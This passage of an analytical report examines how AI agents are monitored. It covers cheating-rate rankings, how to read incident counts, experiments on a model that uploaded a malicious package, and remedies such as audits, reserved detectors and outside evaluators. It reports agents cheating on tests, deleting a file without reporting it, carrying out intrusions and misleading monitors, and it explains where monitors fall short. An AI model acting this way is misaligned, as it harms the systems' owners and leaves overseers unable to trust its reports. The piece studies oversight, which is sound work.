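A high catch rate on staged examples shows that a monitor can detect the behaviour its designers thought of. This is a useful minimum standard, but as with any seeded test, the monitor may catch much less of the real misbehaviour. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations when it judged whether agents would attempt harmful actions.

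### Does a lower count mean better behaviour?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

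| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

(The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).)

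The differences between the top and bottom of the table are very unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences are weaker evidence that the models differ. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others. A few more scenarios of that kind could change the order of the leading models.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it less likely that a low score reflects practice on the same questions. But a developer can still train against well-known kinds of cheating, and a model can recognise that it is being tested even if it hasn't seen the test before. The gap between Google's two models may show that Gemini 4 Neon is better behaved, but the score alone can't rule out these other explanations.

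InternetUA also reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers. People can run these models where no developer monitors them, so developers' reports of misbehaviour will tend to leave out some of the agents that cheat most.

Incident counts are harder to interpret than test scores because they also depend on how hard people look. The number of known intrusions by Claude models rose from none to four in the summer of 2026 only because Anthropic searched for them, and at least one had happened in January. A chart of intrusions by date of discovery would wrongly suggest that the models' behavior suddenly got worse in July and August.

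The number of incidents also depends on how much work agents do. If agents complete ten times as many tasks and monitors of unchanged quality report twice as many incidents, the rate per task has fallen by 80%.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handles this well in its review of cheating on AI tests. Its staff checked every instance of successful cheating it reported, so false positives should be rare. NIST still warns readers to treat the figures as detections by its current tool, which may have missed some cases, not as a claim about how any model behaves.

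A falling count is good evidence of improvement if the count per task also falls, the developer is searching at least as thoroughly as before, and the fall also appears on a measure that wasn't used to train or choose the model. Few published figures meet all three conditions.

Even a truly low rate may not last. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public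 evidence suggested. If limited ability keeps the risk low, a good record with today's models is weak evidence about more capable ones.

### What developers can do that platforms can't

In several ways, a developer is much better placed to monitor an AI agent than an email provider or a social network is to monitor a spammer. A developer can stop an agent halfway through a task, change one fact and see what the same agent does next, as many times as it likes, which no platform can do with a spammer.

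Anthropic did so with the Mythos 5 transcript. Just before the model committed to uploading the malicious package, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. When the researchers stated unambiguously that the system was live, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

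In another experiment, the model received a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it took three turns in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

These experiments provide the comparison group that most of the spam and ad-fraud studies lacked. They also rule out selection, because the researchers reran the same model from the same point. However, the reruns began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, which may itself have made the model more likely to continue, and Anthropic used other models to grade most of the results.

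Developers can also look inside a model for signs that its words don't match its internal state. Anthropic found weak signs of this in Mythos 5, but it trusts these methods less than reading what the model wrote.

Another advantage is that every copy of a model has the same training. A platform that catches one spammer learns little about the next, whereas nine bad runs out of 43 are evidence of how any copy would behave in the same situation. The disadvantage is that if one copy can mislead a monitor in a certain situation, thousands of copies may do the same.

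An agent also differs from a spammer in its motives. Spammers try to get past filters because they lose money when they fail. In the four intrusions, the models were trying to complete the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals. So far, monitors of AI agents have mostly dealt with recklessness and cheating rather than the determined evasion seen in the older cases. Those cases do, however, apply almost unchanged to people who misuse models.

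### Which remedies carry over

#### Random audits

A developer can have people read a random sample of the transcripts that its monitors did not flag. This would work well for common misbehaviour such as cheating, but it would not have found the four intrusions, which took place in seven runs among about 481 million transcripts. A random sample would need about 167 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven.

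Audits also take a lot of reviewers' time. Each run in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions. If a reviewer needs two hours for each long transcript, 3,000 of them would take about three years of full-time work. Sampling more heavily from runs with internet access or powerful permissions would make better use of that time, as long as every run keeps some chance of selection. Auditing customers' transcripts also intrudes on their privacy.

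AI reviewers are cheaper, but they can wrongly accept what an agent writes, as the monitor did with Mythos 5. Anthropic found that copies of the model judged the evidence much better without the surrounding reasoning. As a safeguard, a developer could have one reviewer read the reasoning and another see only the actions and their results. The second reviewer would miss intentions that appear only in the reasoning, so it should supplement the first rather than replace it.

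#### Delayed response

Delayed removal worked on Instagram because the services did not react to it, and because Instagram could undo a follow a day later. When someone misuses AI, a delay can help investigators learn who else is involved before they ban anybody. But the attacker can continue in the meantime, and the harm could be severe if they are breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

The case for delay is weaker for agents. A company can't take back stolen data and may be unable to restore deleted records, so most of the harm may happen before a delayed response arrives. Delay also has less benefit. A blocked agent can try another route within the same run, but a new copy usually won't know about the block unless the developer has used it in training or stored it in the agent's memory. Developers should therefore block dangerous actions immediately and be careful about how they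 use the record of those blocks afterwards.

#### Detectors kept out of training

Feedback from a monitor reaches a model mainly through training, so the counterpart of delayed removal is to keep some detectors and tests solely for measurement. The developer would not use their results to reward or penalise a model, or to choose which model to release.

A developer that reserves a detector for independent checks may learn of a problem and be unable to use its best evidence to fix it. If it trains on the examples the detector found, it loses an independent way to check whether the fix worked. It then has to build another detector, which takes time and requires a new way of looking for the problem. Anthropic has added tests for the behaviour in the four incidents to its routine checks before release. That is sensible, but good scores on those tests will become less informative as developers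 adjust models in response to them.

Developers need discipline to keep reserved detectors out of training. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including exposing models' written reasoning to grading during training. A developer could make such lapses less likely by giving the reserved detectors to a separate team or an outside organisation.

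#### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have already helped once, when Anthropic found the fourth intrusion while preparing transcripts for METR. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

Outside review can expose confidential information, and companies have so far kept much of the control over what is published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the speed of research, not misbehaviour, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check them against that evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions.

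METR acknowledges similar weaknesses in its report on the four companies. METR depends on good relations with them, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A company could also withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its private information. This creates a sampling problem, because the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to withdraw.
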